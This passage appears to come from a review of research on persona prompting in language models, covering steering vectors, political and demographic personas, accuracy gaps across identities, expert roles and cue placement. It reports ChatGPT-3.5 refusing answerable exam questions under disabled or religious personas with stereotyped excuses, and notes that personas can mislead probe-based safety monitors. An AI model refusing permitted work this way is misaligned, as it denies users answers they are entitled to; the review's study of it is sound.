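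Across 30 extractions for each role, every vector was closer to its own role's average than to any other role's. The lawyer and law professor vectors were about 50 degrees apart in Qwen and 37 in Llama, where 0 degrees means the same direction and 90 means unrelated directions. By these measures, both models clearly distinguish the two roles.

Steering worked well only in Qwen. At a temperature of 1, adding the vector raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role from 9.3 to 32 percent, while adding a random direction made no clear difference. A judge model that wasn't told the intended role identified it from six options in 36.9 percent of the steered answers, compared with 17 percent of the unsteered ones. But an ordinary role prompt did equally well overall, and much better on questions from the role's own field, with a success rate of 80 percent compared with 55.6 percent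 for steering. The vector was also no better at keeping the model in role over 30 turns.

In Llama, the vectors passed the same tests of stability and separation but barely changed the answers. The best gain was 7 points, at a temperature of zero, and the role prompt was about 20 points ahead. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues tried the same method with a vector for French, which made Qwen write in French but didn't work on Llama. The method may be at fault rather than the model, since Anthropic had steered the same Llama model with trait vectors. A model can represent a role clearly even if the role's vector is not an effective way to control the model.

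### Political personas

Political identity is the best-studied identity at this level. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through Llama 3.1 8B and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's activations to tell the parties apart. From the middle of the network onwards, the probe scored a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one about 94 percent of the time. The model itself named the right party for only 64.4 percent of the tweets. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but the model's activations seem to contain more information about an author's party than its answers do.

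Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction while it completed 150 political sentences. The model wrote that Medicare for All would be "more equitable and effective" when steered left and "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also invented quotations and attributed them to real politicians from the matching side. These opposite conclusions are hard to explain as a change of style alone. But steering gave imperfect control. When steered right on repealing Obamacare, the model listed medical charities opposed to repeal, and some answers still had a clear political slant when the direction was removed altogether. Tam also derived the direction from text the model was reading, so the experiment doesn't show that a persona prompt uses it.

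*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar control in the same Llama model using a different method, which changes the output of the 256 most politically responsive attention heads (components that pass information between tokens). This moved the model's average position on a political questionnaire in the intended direction, however the prompt was worded.

An actual persona prompt seems to do more than add a direction. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told eight open models to "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or as a conservative Republican. They measured where some 9,500 common words fell on scales such as good to bad and liberal to conservative, which they built from pairs of opposite words. In Llama 3.1 8B without a system prompt, how liberal a word leaned was unrelated to how good it leaned ($r = 0.02$). Under the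 liberal persona the two were strongly correlated ($r = 0.75$), and under the conservative persona the correlation was about as strong but negative. Other concepts shifted too, with "hard", for example, moving closer to "good" and "strong" for the conservative persona.

To see whether these changes resembled real partisan language, Kozlowski and colleagues trained simpler word models on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails. The differences between the two sets of text correlated at 0.64, on average, with the differences between the personas. This supports the idea that a persona prompt draws on text written by the group, or at least by its politicians and media. The evidence isn't decisive, because the largest change was each side's approval of itself, which any caricature of a partisan would include.

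The result also complicates every other measurement that uses a fixed direction. Kozlowski and colleagues trained probes for truth and morality on uncontroversial statements with no persona. When the model was given a persona, the probes stayed accurate on such statements, except for one whose accuracy fell from 97 to 88 percent. On contested questions, their outputs changed to match the persona's views. For conservative moral positions, the median probability of "acceptable" was 3 to 21 percent under the liberal persona and 67 to 97 percent under the conservative one, depending on the probe. A safety monitor built on the default Assistant could therefore give a misleading reading when the model has a persona.

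### Demographic identities

*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (Poonia and Jain, 2025) traces how a single identity word in the prompt affects a model's answers. Poonia and Jain gave small models system prompts that differed only in the word before "student", such as "Asian", "white" or "good", followed by exam questions. They copied the activations of one component from one run into another and checked whether the answer changed. The first layers had the most effect at the identity word, where they seem to add associations to it. Attention layers in the middle of the network then carried the result to the answer. In the smallest model, with about a billion parameters, a few attention heads responded especially to racial labels.

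Poonia and Jain infer that racial labels introduce a bias, because the model's answers improved when they copied in activations from a neutral prompt. But they had selected questions that the model answered correctly with the neutral prompt and incorrectly with the racial one, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The experiment is better evidence of where the model processes the label than of whether the label does harm. The effects were also tiny. Even words like "bad" lowered the average probability of a correct answer by only about a quarter of a percentage point compared with words like "good".

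None of this shows whether a model represents a group accurately. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared activations in Mistral-7B, a base model, with Pew Research Center survey answers for 169 American groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For each pair of groups, Robbani calculated how differently people had answered and how far apart the model's activations were. If the model represents public opinion accurately, groups that answer alike should have activations that are close together.

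The map was fairly good in places. The correlation between the two sets of distances reached 0.63 after corrections for picking the best of more than a thousand locations, and one attention head tracked real differences across all six types of group. The map was worst for groups defined by race and religion, and the result for these groups depended heavily on wording. At the best location for them, the correlation was 0.16 with one prompt template and 0.45 with another. A second family of models showed a similar pattern.

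However, Mistral hardly used this map when it answered. Replacing the whole identity in the prompt changed the predicted answers by less than 2 percent of their total error, or 3.9 percent in a chat version of the model. On one question, real answers from people aged 18 to 29 and people aged 50 to 64 differed by 11 points, while the model's answers for the two groups differed by 1.7. Robbani also copied activations from one identity to another, which had the clearest effect for groups defined by race and political ideology, where the map was among the least accurate.

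Reading the best attention head directly gave estimates 21 to 31 percent closer to the survey results than the model's own answers. But these estimates barely captured which groups were more favourable on a given question, and averaging the other groups' real answers did better. The head encodes roughly which groups resemble each other, but not in enough detail to replace a survey.

The style reading predicts Robbani's result for bare answers, and a strong form of persona selection is hard to reconcile with it. But Mistral-7B is small and old, and the test used the probabilities of single answer letters. Kozlowski and colleagues found that one line of prompt produced large changes, using chat models and identities with an explicit political position. "Conservative Republican" may give a model much more information about what to answer than an age or a race does.

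## Experiments on questions with right answers

When a persona changes a model's opinion on taxes, the change may be accurate, because real groups disagree about taxes. That explanation doesn't work for exam questions, such as the formula for table salt, because being religious gives people no reason to answer differently. If a model's chemistry score falls when the prompt says "a religious person", the fall must come from the model's associations with the label or from the change in wording.

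Some persona prompts also tell the model to match the persona's knowledge. Most people would fail a college chemistry exam, so a faithful imitation of almost anyone would score worse than the default Assistant. But that would lower every persona's score, including that of "a human", and wouldn't explain why a disabled persona scores lower than an able-bodied one. The useful comparisons are between personas that differ only in the group label, or between a persona and "a human". Education is an exception, since a model playing someone who left school at eleven probably should get more questions wrong.

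### Nineteen identities and 24 exams

In 2023 Gupta and colleagues carried out the first large experiment of this kind, mainly on the June 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5. They tested 19 personas covering disability, religion, race, gender and politics, each on nearly 4,000 questions from 24 datasets. Twenty-two of the datasets came from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects from abstract algebra to professional law. The other two tested reasoning about sports and the writing of short Python programs. The scores are averages over repeated runs with the three instructions quoted earlier.

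Most personas scored below the "Human" baseline. The physically-disabled and religious personas did worst, with average accuracy more than 35 percent lower in relative terms (a score of 60 out of 100 would fall below 39). The man, woman and Caucasian personas showed no significant overall drop, which gives some hint of the demographics the model associates with "Human" when the prompt specifies nothing else.

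The losses often followed stereotypes. The religious persona lost 69 percent of its accuracy in college chemistry but only 11 percent in high school world history. Changing "Atheist" to "Religious" lowered accuracy in college physics by 56 percent. The Jewish persona outscored the Christian one in science and maths, and the Trump supporter did 27 percent worse than the Obama supporter on questions about moral scenarios. The college subjects have only about 100 questions each, so these extreme figures are rough. But the disabled persona did significantly worse than the able-bodied one on 23 of the 24 datasets, which is very hard to attribute to chance.

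When Gupta and colleagues asked the same model directly whether disability affects mathematical ability, it answered no. Post-training had apparently made the model reject the stereotype when asked about it, without removing the association from its role-play.

The study's best-known figures are that 80 percent of personas showed bias in ChatGPT-3.5 and 42 percent in GPT-4-Turbo, but these don't measure quite the same thing. For ChatGPT-3.5, a persona counted as biased if its accuracy dropped on at least one of 24 datasets, which is an easy criterion to meet. For GPT-4-Turbo, Gupta and colleagues tested only 12 personas, with one instruction and one run. Five of them, or 42 percent, had an overall accuracy significantly different from the "Human" score.

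Even so, GPT-4-Turbo clearly did better, with a far smaller gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas. Its differences between paired personas peaked at about 20 percent on single datasets. The November 2023 version of ChatGPT-3.5, however, had larger drops than the June version, and all 12 personas scored significantly below "Human". Llama-2-70b-chat, an open model, had significant drops for ten of the 12. Its gap between the disabled and able-bodied personas was smaller than ChatGPT-3.5's, but its gaps by race and gender were larger.

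### Refusals, silent errors and attempted repairs

Many of ChatGPT-3.5's errors were refusals to answer. With the disabled persona, it refused a law question on the grounds that it was "unable to physically perform tasks such as conducting legal research". With the religious persona, it cited a lack of expertise in physics. Refusals made up 58 percent of the disabled persona's errors and 49 percent of the religious persona's, but less than 11 percent for personas defined by race, gender or politics.

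A refusal is easy to notice, but a wrong answer with confident working looks much like a right one. To find such errors, Gupta and colleagues compared pairs of personas only on questions that both had attempted. Large gaps remained. In college maths, for example, the Trump supporter scored 39 percent lower than the Obama supporter. The size of that gap is uncertain because it comes from a single run for each persona on a 99-question exam, but for users it matters more that such errors occur at all.

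They then tried to fix the problem by adding a sentence to the prompt. They tested three: the warning against stereotypes mentioned earlier, an instruction not to refuse, and an instruction to treat the role's abilities as equal to any human's. On two pairs of personas and four datasets per pair, none of these helped much, and the last one widened the gap between the atheist and religious personas.

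Adding relevant expertise to the persona did work. The model did much better in history as "a physically disabled historian" than as "a physically disabled person". But this fix needs a different job title for every subject, so it doesn't suit a general chatbot, whose developer can't know the subject of the next question. A general instruction to assume expertise in the subject worked less well.

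The results also depended on the wording of the instruction. The disabled persona's average drop was 53 percent with one of the three instructions and 40 percent across all three. Since wording changed the result this much for a single identity, it could also cause some of the differences between identities.

### Thirty ways to say "helpful assistant"

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly with no persona and 57 percent as "a gay person". The three-point drop may come from the identity, but adding almost any sentence to a prompt will change a few answers.

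To separate the two causes, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) had each model answer the same questions under thirty wordings of "helpful assistant", the original and 29 paraphrases written by GPT-4. For example, a score of 57 percent for "a gay person" would be unremarkable if the thirty scores ranged from 56 to 62 percent, but wording alone would be a poor explanation for it if they ranged only from 59.5 to 60.5.

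A comparison of personas with paraphrases has to use the whole spread of scores, not just the extremes. Luz de Araujo and Roth tested 162 personas and only thirty paraphrases, and the lowest of 162 scores will usually be lower than the lowest of thirty even if identity has no effect. They found that scores varied more across personas than across paraphrases in all seven models and on every dataset, while the paraphrase scores mostly stayed close to the score with no persona.

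Some rankings also recurred across models, which random sensitivity to wording wouldn't produce. On MMLU, personas with more education scored higher on average, as expected, with graduates first. "Man" and "woman" consistently outscored "nonbinary person" and "transgender person", and it is hard to think of a good reason for that.

The largest gap between personas was 38.56 percentage points, for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about popular misconceptions. "Asexual person" scored highest and "person with fascism ideology" lowest. That low score could partly reflect accurate role-play, because a fascist might well believe some of the falsehoods in the test. GPT-4 had the smallest gap of the seven models, at 4.58 points.

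A third dataset, BBQ, asks questions about people from different social groups. Half of the questions can't be answered from the text, so the right choice is "unknown". All 18 personas whose own group appears in the dataset ranked lower for accuracy on questions about that group than they did overall. For example, a model playing a gay person was more likely than models playing other personas to answer "the gay person" when the right choice was "unknown". These answers often went against the usual stereotype, so the personas looked less biased towards their own group even though they were wrong more often.

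The control is limited because it varies the wording of only one persona. Gemma-7b, a small open model from Google, refused 28.73 percent of prompts with the persona "black person" and 3.00 percent with "african-american person". Most Americans would consider these nearly the same group, but a researcher who used only one label would have reported very different results depending on which they chose. A stricter control would also paraphrase each identity.

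### A favourite colour can lower the score

Another way to judge an identity's effect is to compare it with the effect of a trivial detail. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models details such as "Your name is Fatima" or "Your favorite color is green" and tested them on 27 tasks in maths, reasoning and factual knowledge, 21,575 questions in total. The models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, all released in 2024, and had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

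Including an irrelevant name or colour in the prompt significantly changed performance on between 14 and 59 percent of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of detail. The largest drop was almost 30 percentage points. For each task, the measure uses the worst of twelve names or six colours, so it exaggerates the effect of a typical one. But when Luz de Araujo and colleagues estimated average effects with a regression, irrelevant details still lowered scores significantly.

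Names can suggest an ethnicity, so a drop in accuracy for "Fatima" might involve a stereotype. A stereotype is a much less likely explanation for the effect of a fondness for green, but colours affected Llama-3.1-70B on 59 percent of tasks. A small drop for "a Hispanic person" is therefore weak evidence of prejudice about Hispanic people's abilities unless it exceeds the drop for a colour. The drops of over 35 percent in ChatGPT-3.5 are stronger evidence of prejudice, particularly since its refusals often included the stereotype explicitly.

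Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tested ways to reduce the effect of irrelevant persona attributes. They told the model that these attributes shouldn't affect the quality of its answers, had it answer without a persona and then revise the answer in character, or did both. In the two largest Llama and Qwen models, this made scores less sensitive to names and colours. In the smaller models, it tended to make things worse. The revision method can also cause problems when a persona *should* change the answer, because a model that has already written a graduate's answer may not produce a convincing schoolchild's.

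### Unstable multiple-choice answers

In *Persona Non Grata* (July 2026), Guerra-Solano and Li examined what happens when researchers vary the whole set-up of such an experiment. They gave five small open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, 41 personas and about 5,000 questions. They combined four ways of assigning the persona, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures into 48 settings, all similar to those used in earlier studies.

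Average accuracy changed only moderately. For Qwen2.5-7B, two settings picked at random differed by about 1 percentage point, and for Llama-3.1-8B by 3 points. But the questions that a persona got right changed a lot. If $C(p,s)$ is the set of questions that persona $p$ answers correctly in setting $s$, and $P$ is the set of personas, the measure is

$$I_Q = 1 - \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \frac{\left|\bigcap_{s} C(p,s)\right|}{\left|\bigcup_{s} C(p,s)\right|}$$

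The fraction divides the number of questions answered correctly in all 48 settings by the number answered correctly in at least one. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 58 percent. This is a demanding test. A model with a 98 percent chance of answering a question correctly in each setting, independently of the others, would be right in all 48 only 38 percent of the time ($0.98^{48} \approx 0.38$).

The best and worst personas changed between a stable setting and an unstable one. Someone who ran the experiment once might conclude that a model underrates one group, while someone who asked for an explanation with each answer might name a different group. The format of the question caused more instability than either the persona instruction or the temperature. Instability was about the same for every kind of persona, so Guerra-Solano and Li show that persona experiments are fragile, but not that personas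 cause the fragility.

This mostly casts doubt on rankings and gaps of a few points. The setting shifts accuracy by 1 to 7 points across these five models, which is too small an effect to explain a loss of a third of all correct answers.

### Newer models

The most detailed test of more recent models concerns programming, and its prompts describe the user instead of giving the model an identity. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (September 2026), Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues told models that they were assisting a developer with a certain background. (The first author is Anubhav Gupta, not the Shashank Gupta of the 2023 study.) The 18 descriptions combined three nationalities (Brazilian, Indian and Spanish), three genders and two levels of experience. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open model GPT-OSS-120B, both from 2025, on 1,055 competitive programming problems.

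Gemini solved 67.58 percent of the problems with a neutral prompt and an average of 66.04 percent when the prompt described the user. Only one of the 18 drops was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It occurred when the prompt described the user as a junior, non-binary Indian developer, and Gemini solved 63.98 percent. This prompt and the neutral one led to different outcomes on 118 problems, and Gemini solved 78 of those with the neutral prompt.

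All 18 descriptions scored below neutral, but they were all compared with the same neutral run, so if that run came out a point too high by chance, all 18 would look worse than they are. There was also no innocuous description for comparison, such as a developer who likes green. Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues had tried five ways of including the description and picked the one that left the most traces of it in the output. About two thirds of Gemini's responses contained a culturally specific greeting such as "Namaste" or "Olá", so the model was certainly using the description, even if this rarely broke the program.

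GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy instead rose by 3.4 to 5.7 percent for every description. This increase is difficult to interpret because about a fifth of the model's responses were missing, mostly for hard problems, and the neutral prompt had the most missing responses. Still, the opposite results from two models make it unlikely that describing a user's background generally harms the code that models write.

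Evidence on frontier models with assigned personas is scarce. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (October 2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria. The frontier models' scores differed by at most 0.8 points across demographic personas. Weaker models' scores changed much more. LLaMA 3.1 8B gained 10.4 points on average with a persona, while AfriqueQwen 14B lost roughly five to six points with every persona, from a baseline of 93.2 percent.

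A difference of 0.8 points is tiny compared with the gaps in ChatGPT-3.5, and it is consistent with GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4 being the steadiest models in the studies that tested them. One set of questions about one culture can't show whether personas affect scores in chemistry or law. Strong models also get so many standard exam questions right that there is little room for a persona to lower the score, so a fair test would need questions that they often get wrong.

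### Whether expert personas help

Many developers assign a role because they expect better answers, as Anthropic once promised. The main evidence against that expectation is *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, by Zheng, Pei and colleagues, which first appeared in 2023. The revised version covers nine open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. The models answered 2,410 MMLU questions in 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as "mother" or "friend".

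No role did significantly better than a prompt without one. Some roles made Llama-3-70B and Mistral-7B worse, and none had any significant effect on the 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, did only about 0.4 percentage points better than roles that didn't. "You are talking to a lawyer" worked slightly better than "You are a lawyer".

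Zheng and colleagues also looked for the best role for each question. Accuracy rose considerably when they chose the role afterwards, using the correct answers. But with 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one will often be right by luck. Software trained to choose the role in advance did little better than random choice, and for Qwen it did worse.

Other results are more favourable to expert personas. In the 2024 study by Luz de Araujo and Roth, "psychologist" ranked first among the prompts on psychology questions, while the prompt without a persona ranked third. On MMLU as a whole, however, "psychologist" ranked 56th and the prompt without a persona ranked first. In the 2025 study with names and colours, expert personas improved accuracy or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of tasks, depending on the model and type of expert. The gains came mainly from personas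 that another model wrote for each question, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization". These personas also indicate the question's topic, so the benefit may come from this hint rather than the role.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, tested six open models and found that expert personas helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 percent with no persona to 68.0 percent with a minimal expert persona and 66.3 percent with a long one. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly calculated the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice, but got it wrong when given a maths expert persona. On open-ended tasks scored by another model, expert personas lowered scores for coding but raised them for writing, extracting information and explaining science.

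A study from May 2026 shows the benefits for open-ended questions more clearly. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, law, finance, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 then scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. The last column shows the results when software picked the most suitable of 38 detailed roles.

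| Measure | No role | General expert | Specific role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.82 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.72 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.63 | 4.81 |
| Average of all six measures | 4.39 | 4.37 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. The specific role scored slightly higher than no role (4.40 against 4.38) when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain on the stairs, but lower (4.32 against 4.44) when they wanted an explanation, for example of how interest rates affect inflation.

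Expert personas can improve some answers without making the model more accurate. A persona doesn't give the model new facts, so if it doesn't know which Minoan palace is the largest, calling it an archaeologist won't help. If it does know, it will usually answer correctly without the persona. But a question about chest pain has many acceptable answers, and a cardiologist persona makes the model more likely to mention warning signs and recommend seeing a doctor, improvements that a multiple-choice exam doesn't measure.

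It is less clear why an expert persona would lower accuracy. Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn facts in pre-training and tone and format in post-training, and that a persona strengthens tone and format but weakens factual recall. This fits their finding that longer personas improved style more but also harmed recall more. Their explanation doesn't account for why 162 short roles didn't affect Qwen 2.5's accuracy, so the length of the prompt and the choice of model probably both matter.

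The gains should also be read with some caution because both 2026 studies used a language model as the judge. Xiao and colleagues found that answers given in a specific role were much longer, and model judges are known to rate longer answers more highly. Hu and colleagues say that their science expert persona added no knowledge and only produced the structured format that the judge rewarded.

They also tested expert personas on questions outside their field. In models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, every persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whatever its field. The improvement seems to have come from the extra text in the prompt. A developer who finds that "You are a physicist" improves answers about physics can check whether the expertise matters by also trying "You are a poet" in a prompt of the same length.

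## Experiments on opinions, values and consistency

Opinion questions, such as those about tax policy, have no correct answers, so experimenters can't count a persona's errors. They can still measure whether the persona changes a model's answers, by how much, and whether the answers change in the same way in another task or model. They need survey data to establish whether real people would give the new answers.

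### Measuring the effect of one attribute

The cleanest method is to ask a model the same question twice, with prompts that differ in a single attribute. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, used questions with two options, A and B. From the probabilities that a model gives the two answers, they calculated the *log odds*:

$$z(q, P) = \log p(A \mid q, P) - \log p(B \mid q, P)$$

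Here $q$ is the question and $P$ the persona prompt. A value of zero means that the model favours neither option, and a positive value means that it favours A. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the same except for one attribute, the effect of that attribute is

$$d = z(q, P_1) - z(q, P_2)$$

One of their questions offers a choice between joining a neighbourhood clean-up (A) and visiting an exhibition (B). Suppose a model picks the clean-up with 60 percent probability when the prompt includes "You prefer to be alone" and 80 percent when it includes "You enjoy company". The log odds are $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ and $\log(0.8/0.2) \approx 1.39$, so the effect of the attribute is 0.98.

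Subtracting the percentages would understate effects on questions where the model already strongly favors one answer. A rise from 95 to 98 percent is only three points, but it cuts the probability of the other answer from one in 20 to one in 50. In log odds, the rise is therefore 0.95, nearly as much as a rise from 60 to 80 percent.

The measure can also exaggerate differences that nobody would notice. A rise in the probability of A from 99.9 to 99.99 percent counts as an effect of 2.3, although a reader would see A almost every time in both cases. Such extreme probabilities are common. In the survey part of *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 99.9 percent in 88 percent of cases. The probabilities also come from the first token of the reply, and a model may choose a different option when it writes a full answer.

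### What carries over to another model or wording

Zhou and colleagues tested 57 attributes, from age and gender to risk tolerance, sleep quality and caregiving. They expressed these in 287 short statements, such as "You use a wheelchair for mobility." Each prompt contained one statement, a situation and two options. They ran the prompts on seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using the base and post-trained versions of each.

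A one-line persona often had a large effect. In the post-trained version of OLMo-3, the typical effect was 1.72, enough to move a model from an even split between two options to about 85 percent for one of them. In Qwen2.5 it was 6.68, enough to move it to 99.9 percent. Robbani found much smaller shifts in Mistral-7B, perhaps partly because the prompts in that study named demographic groups, while many of the 57 attributes are preferences or values that bear directly on the choice.

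Post-training changed these effects unevenly. In OLMo-3 it strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations of attribute and question type, but it weakened the effect of gender in all three question types. Zhou and colleagues describe each change by a multiplier, or *gain*. For example, if a statement about risk and a gender label both have an effect of 0.4 in the base model, and effects of 1.2 and 0.2 after post-training, their gains are 3 and 0.5. The best single gain for both would be 1.75, which predicts an effect of 0.7 for each and is off by 0.5 in both cases.

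The researchers tested whether the separate gains reflected a real pattern by estimating them from 181 questions and using them to predict the effects on 45 new ones. Separate gains predicted the effects significantly better than a single gain in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5. The improvement was modest even in OLMo-3, where the typical prediction error fell by about 4 percent.

The gains transferred poorly to other models. Zhou and colleagues adjusted the overall strength of one model pair's gains to suit another pair, then used them to predict the second pair's effects. In 40 of 42 transfers, these gains did worse than a single multiplier for all attributes. A more flexible adjustment removed the significant losses but brought no significant benefit. The finding that post-training strengthens the effect of risk attitudes and weakens that of gender in OLMo-3 may therefore not hold for Llama.

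Rewording the prompt caused a similar problem within one model. After a change in wording, such as describing the persona in the third person, re-estimated gains predicted better than the old ones in all six pairs tested. Changing only the sample questions did less harm, and the old gains still predicted better than a single multiplier in four of the six pairs.

The gains under the old and new wordings correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 when the calculation included their shared average, but at only 0.15 to 0.63 without it. The higher correlations mostly reflect a change in the overall strength of persona effects after post-training, so they provide little evidence about which attributes' effects changed most.

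In the base models, adding or changing a trait in a full profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect that the trait had alone. The other details may have already determined the answer, or one line may have less influence in a prompt of several thousand tokens. The experiment can't separate these explanations. In either case, a bias test with the prompt "You are a Hispanic woman" may be a poor guide to the behavior of a digital twin whose prompt mentions the same fact among hundreds of others.

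Measuring again for every model and wording is safest but laborious. Zhou and colleagues got reliable updates with 64 questions per attribute, or about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models. They used small models and invented questions untested on people, so effect sizes may well differ elsewhere. Still, effects that don't transfer between small models are unlikely to transfer neatly to large ones.

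### Labels, names and interviews

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues compared nine common ways of writing a demographic persona. Each paired one of three formats (a direct "You are", a third-person description or an interview) with one of three identity cues: a label such as "a Hispanic woman", a category and value such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Five open models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender.

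The clearest effect was on the language of the reply. All the prompts were in English, but up to 10.5 percent of the texts for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8 percent for any other racial or ethnic group. That average covers prompts with very different rates. OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 percent of its Hispanic self-descriptions in another language when the prompt used the plain label in the third person, but none when it used a surname or put the same plain label in an interview. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could therefore find a serious problem with Hispanic personas or no problem at all.

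Names and interviews also led to less stereotyped wording in all five models, and generally to more varied texts within each group. With names, part of the improvement may come from the model not associating the name with the intended group, which leaves less opportunity to stereotype that group. For example, some surnames that are common among Black Americans produced French characters, including a "Mr. Jeanbaptiste" from Paris. This can't explain the improvement with interviews, which usually state the group outright.

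The differences between formats were smaller for survey questions. Of the models tested, OLMo-2-7B gave the answers closest to real opinion, and the interview format brought them somewhat closer, but all nine formats gave similar results. A prompt's wording seems to matter more when the model writes at length than when it chooses an option.

### Six cues for the same user

Models also respond differently to different descriptions of the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) studied personas that describe the user rather than the model. It conveyed a user's age, gender or race in six ways: a name or an explicit statement, each in either the system prompt or the user's message, and an earlier conversation written by either a real person or a language model. Seven models gave more than ten million replies to requests for medical, legal and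 salary advice, moral judgements and political writing.

The researchers tested 24 combinations of a task and a demographic variable for differences between groups. The table shows how many combinations had significant differences under three of the cues.

| Cue | Combinations with significant differences |
|---|---|
| Name in the system prompt | 1 of 24 |
| Earlier conversation with a real person | 9 of 24 |
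| Explicit statement in the user's message | 20 of 24 |

With this many replies, even small differences are statistically significant, so the counts are weak evidence of how much the advice changed. But they show how much a finding of bias can depend on the cue. For example, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users, but only when the prompt stated their age. On two of the tasks, the difference between Black and White users reversed direction when the cue was a conversation history instead of an explicit statement.

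The results for the six cues still correlated at 0.91 to 0.96, because most of the variation came from the questions. Whatever the cue, a model is more likely to recommend a doctor to a user who describes chest pain than to one who describes a mild cold. The results can therefore correlate highly across questions while differing on the much smaller gaps between groups.

An earlier conversation is the most natural of these cues, since every message after the first in a real chat follows one. People rarely write "I am a Hispanic woman" before asking about a headache. When they do, a model may reasonably take it as a request to use the information, so Weeber and colleagues think that testing with explicit statements can overstate how much a user's identity affects responses in ordinary use.

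### System prompt or user message?

Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when the identity was in the user's message than in the system prompt, and attributed this to its later position, next to the question. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, had reported the opposite. They told six commercial models from 2024 which of 50 groups the user belonged to, asked for descriptions of all 50 groups, and measured how much the negativity of each description depended on the user. In five of the six models, negativity varied more with the user's identity when it was in the system prompt. The gap was widest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and almost zero for GPT-4o mini.

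Claude 3.5 Sonnet's description of centrists changed depending on where the prompt identified the user as a nationalist. When the system prompt did so, the model described centrists as people who "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the user's message did so, it described them as people who judge issues case by case.

Neumann and colleagues also had the models rank four cases in each of 40 scenarios, such as patients waiting for an organ transplant. The user's identity should have been irrelevant, but the rankings differed between the two placements. When the system prompt described the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro swapped the second and third patients and wrote its reasons in an imitation of African American speech. It had treated information about the user as a role to play. Some models went further and began replies with phrases such as "As someone living with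 a chronic condition", although nobody had told them to adopt that identity.

However, the two prompts differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" followed by the group. The system prompt used "You are talking to" followed by the group, and also instructed the model to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction alone could explain why the model took a nationalist's side or changed its way of speaking. Weeber and colleagues used plainer system prompts, such as "The user is" followed by the gender, and found weaker effects there. The tasks also differed, since a description of centrists leaves much more room for slant than a yes-or-no answer about seeing a doctor.

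A fair test of placement would compare the same sentence in the system prompt and in the user's message. Neither study settles how placement affects assigned personas, because both mainly concern the user's identity. Lutz and colleagues studied assigned personas but always put them in the user's message. They expect that models would break character less often if the personas were in the system prompt.

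### The same persona in surveys, essays and chats

A model may express an assigned persona in a questionnaire but not in a conversation. In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) assigned five open models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political stance. The models filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered open questions in short and longer chats. GPT-4o then judged which traits the open-ended texts expressed.

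The researchers measured consistency by *entropy*, which is 0 when every reply expresses the same trait and 1 when the replies are evenly spread:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_{x \in X} P(x) \log P(x)}{\log |X|}$$

$X$ is the set of possible labels, such as "happy" and "sad", and $P(x)$ is the share of replies with label $x$. The entropy is 0.47 if nine of ten replies are happy and one is sad, and 0.72 if eight are happy and two are sad.

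The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The first column of figures is for traits the persona mentioned, and the second is for the same traits when the persona didn't mention them.

| Trait measured | Entropy when assigned | Entropy when not assigned |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.07 | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Occupation | 0.23 | 0.49 to 0.62 |
| Personality | 0.27 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Political stance | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.79 |

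Assigning an occupation or a political stance made the model much more consistent about that attribute, but assigning a personality did not, because the model was already steadily cheerful, agreeable and conscientious without other instructions. The researchers found that models had trouble playing antagonistic or careless people, so a persona with those traits sometimes became polite again. Low entropy, meaning little variation in the answers, can therefore mean either that a model is following its persona or that it is ignoring it.

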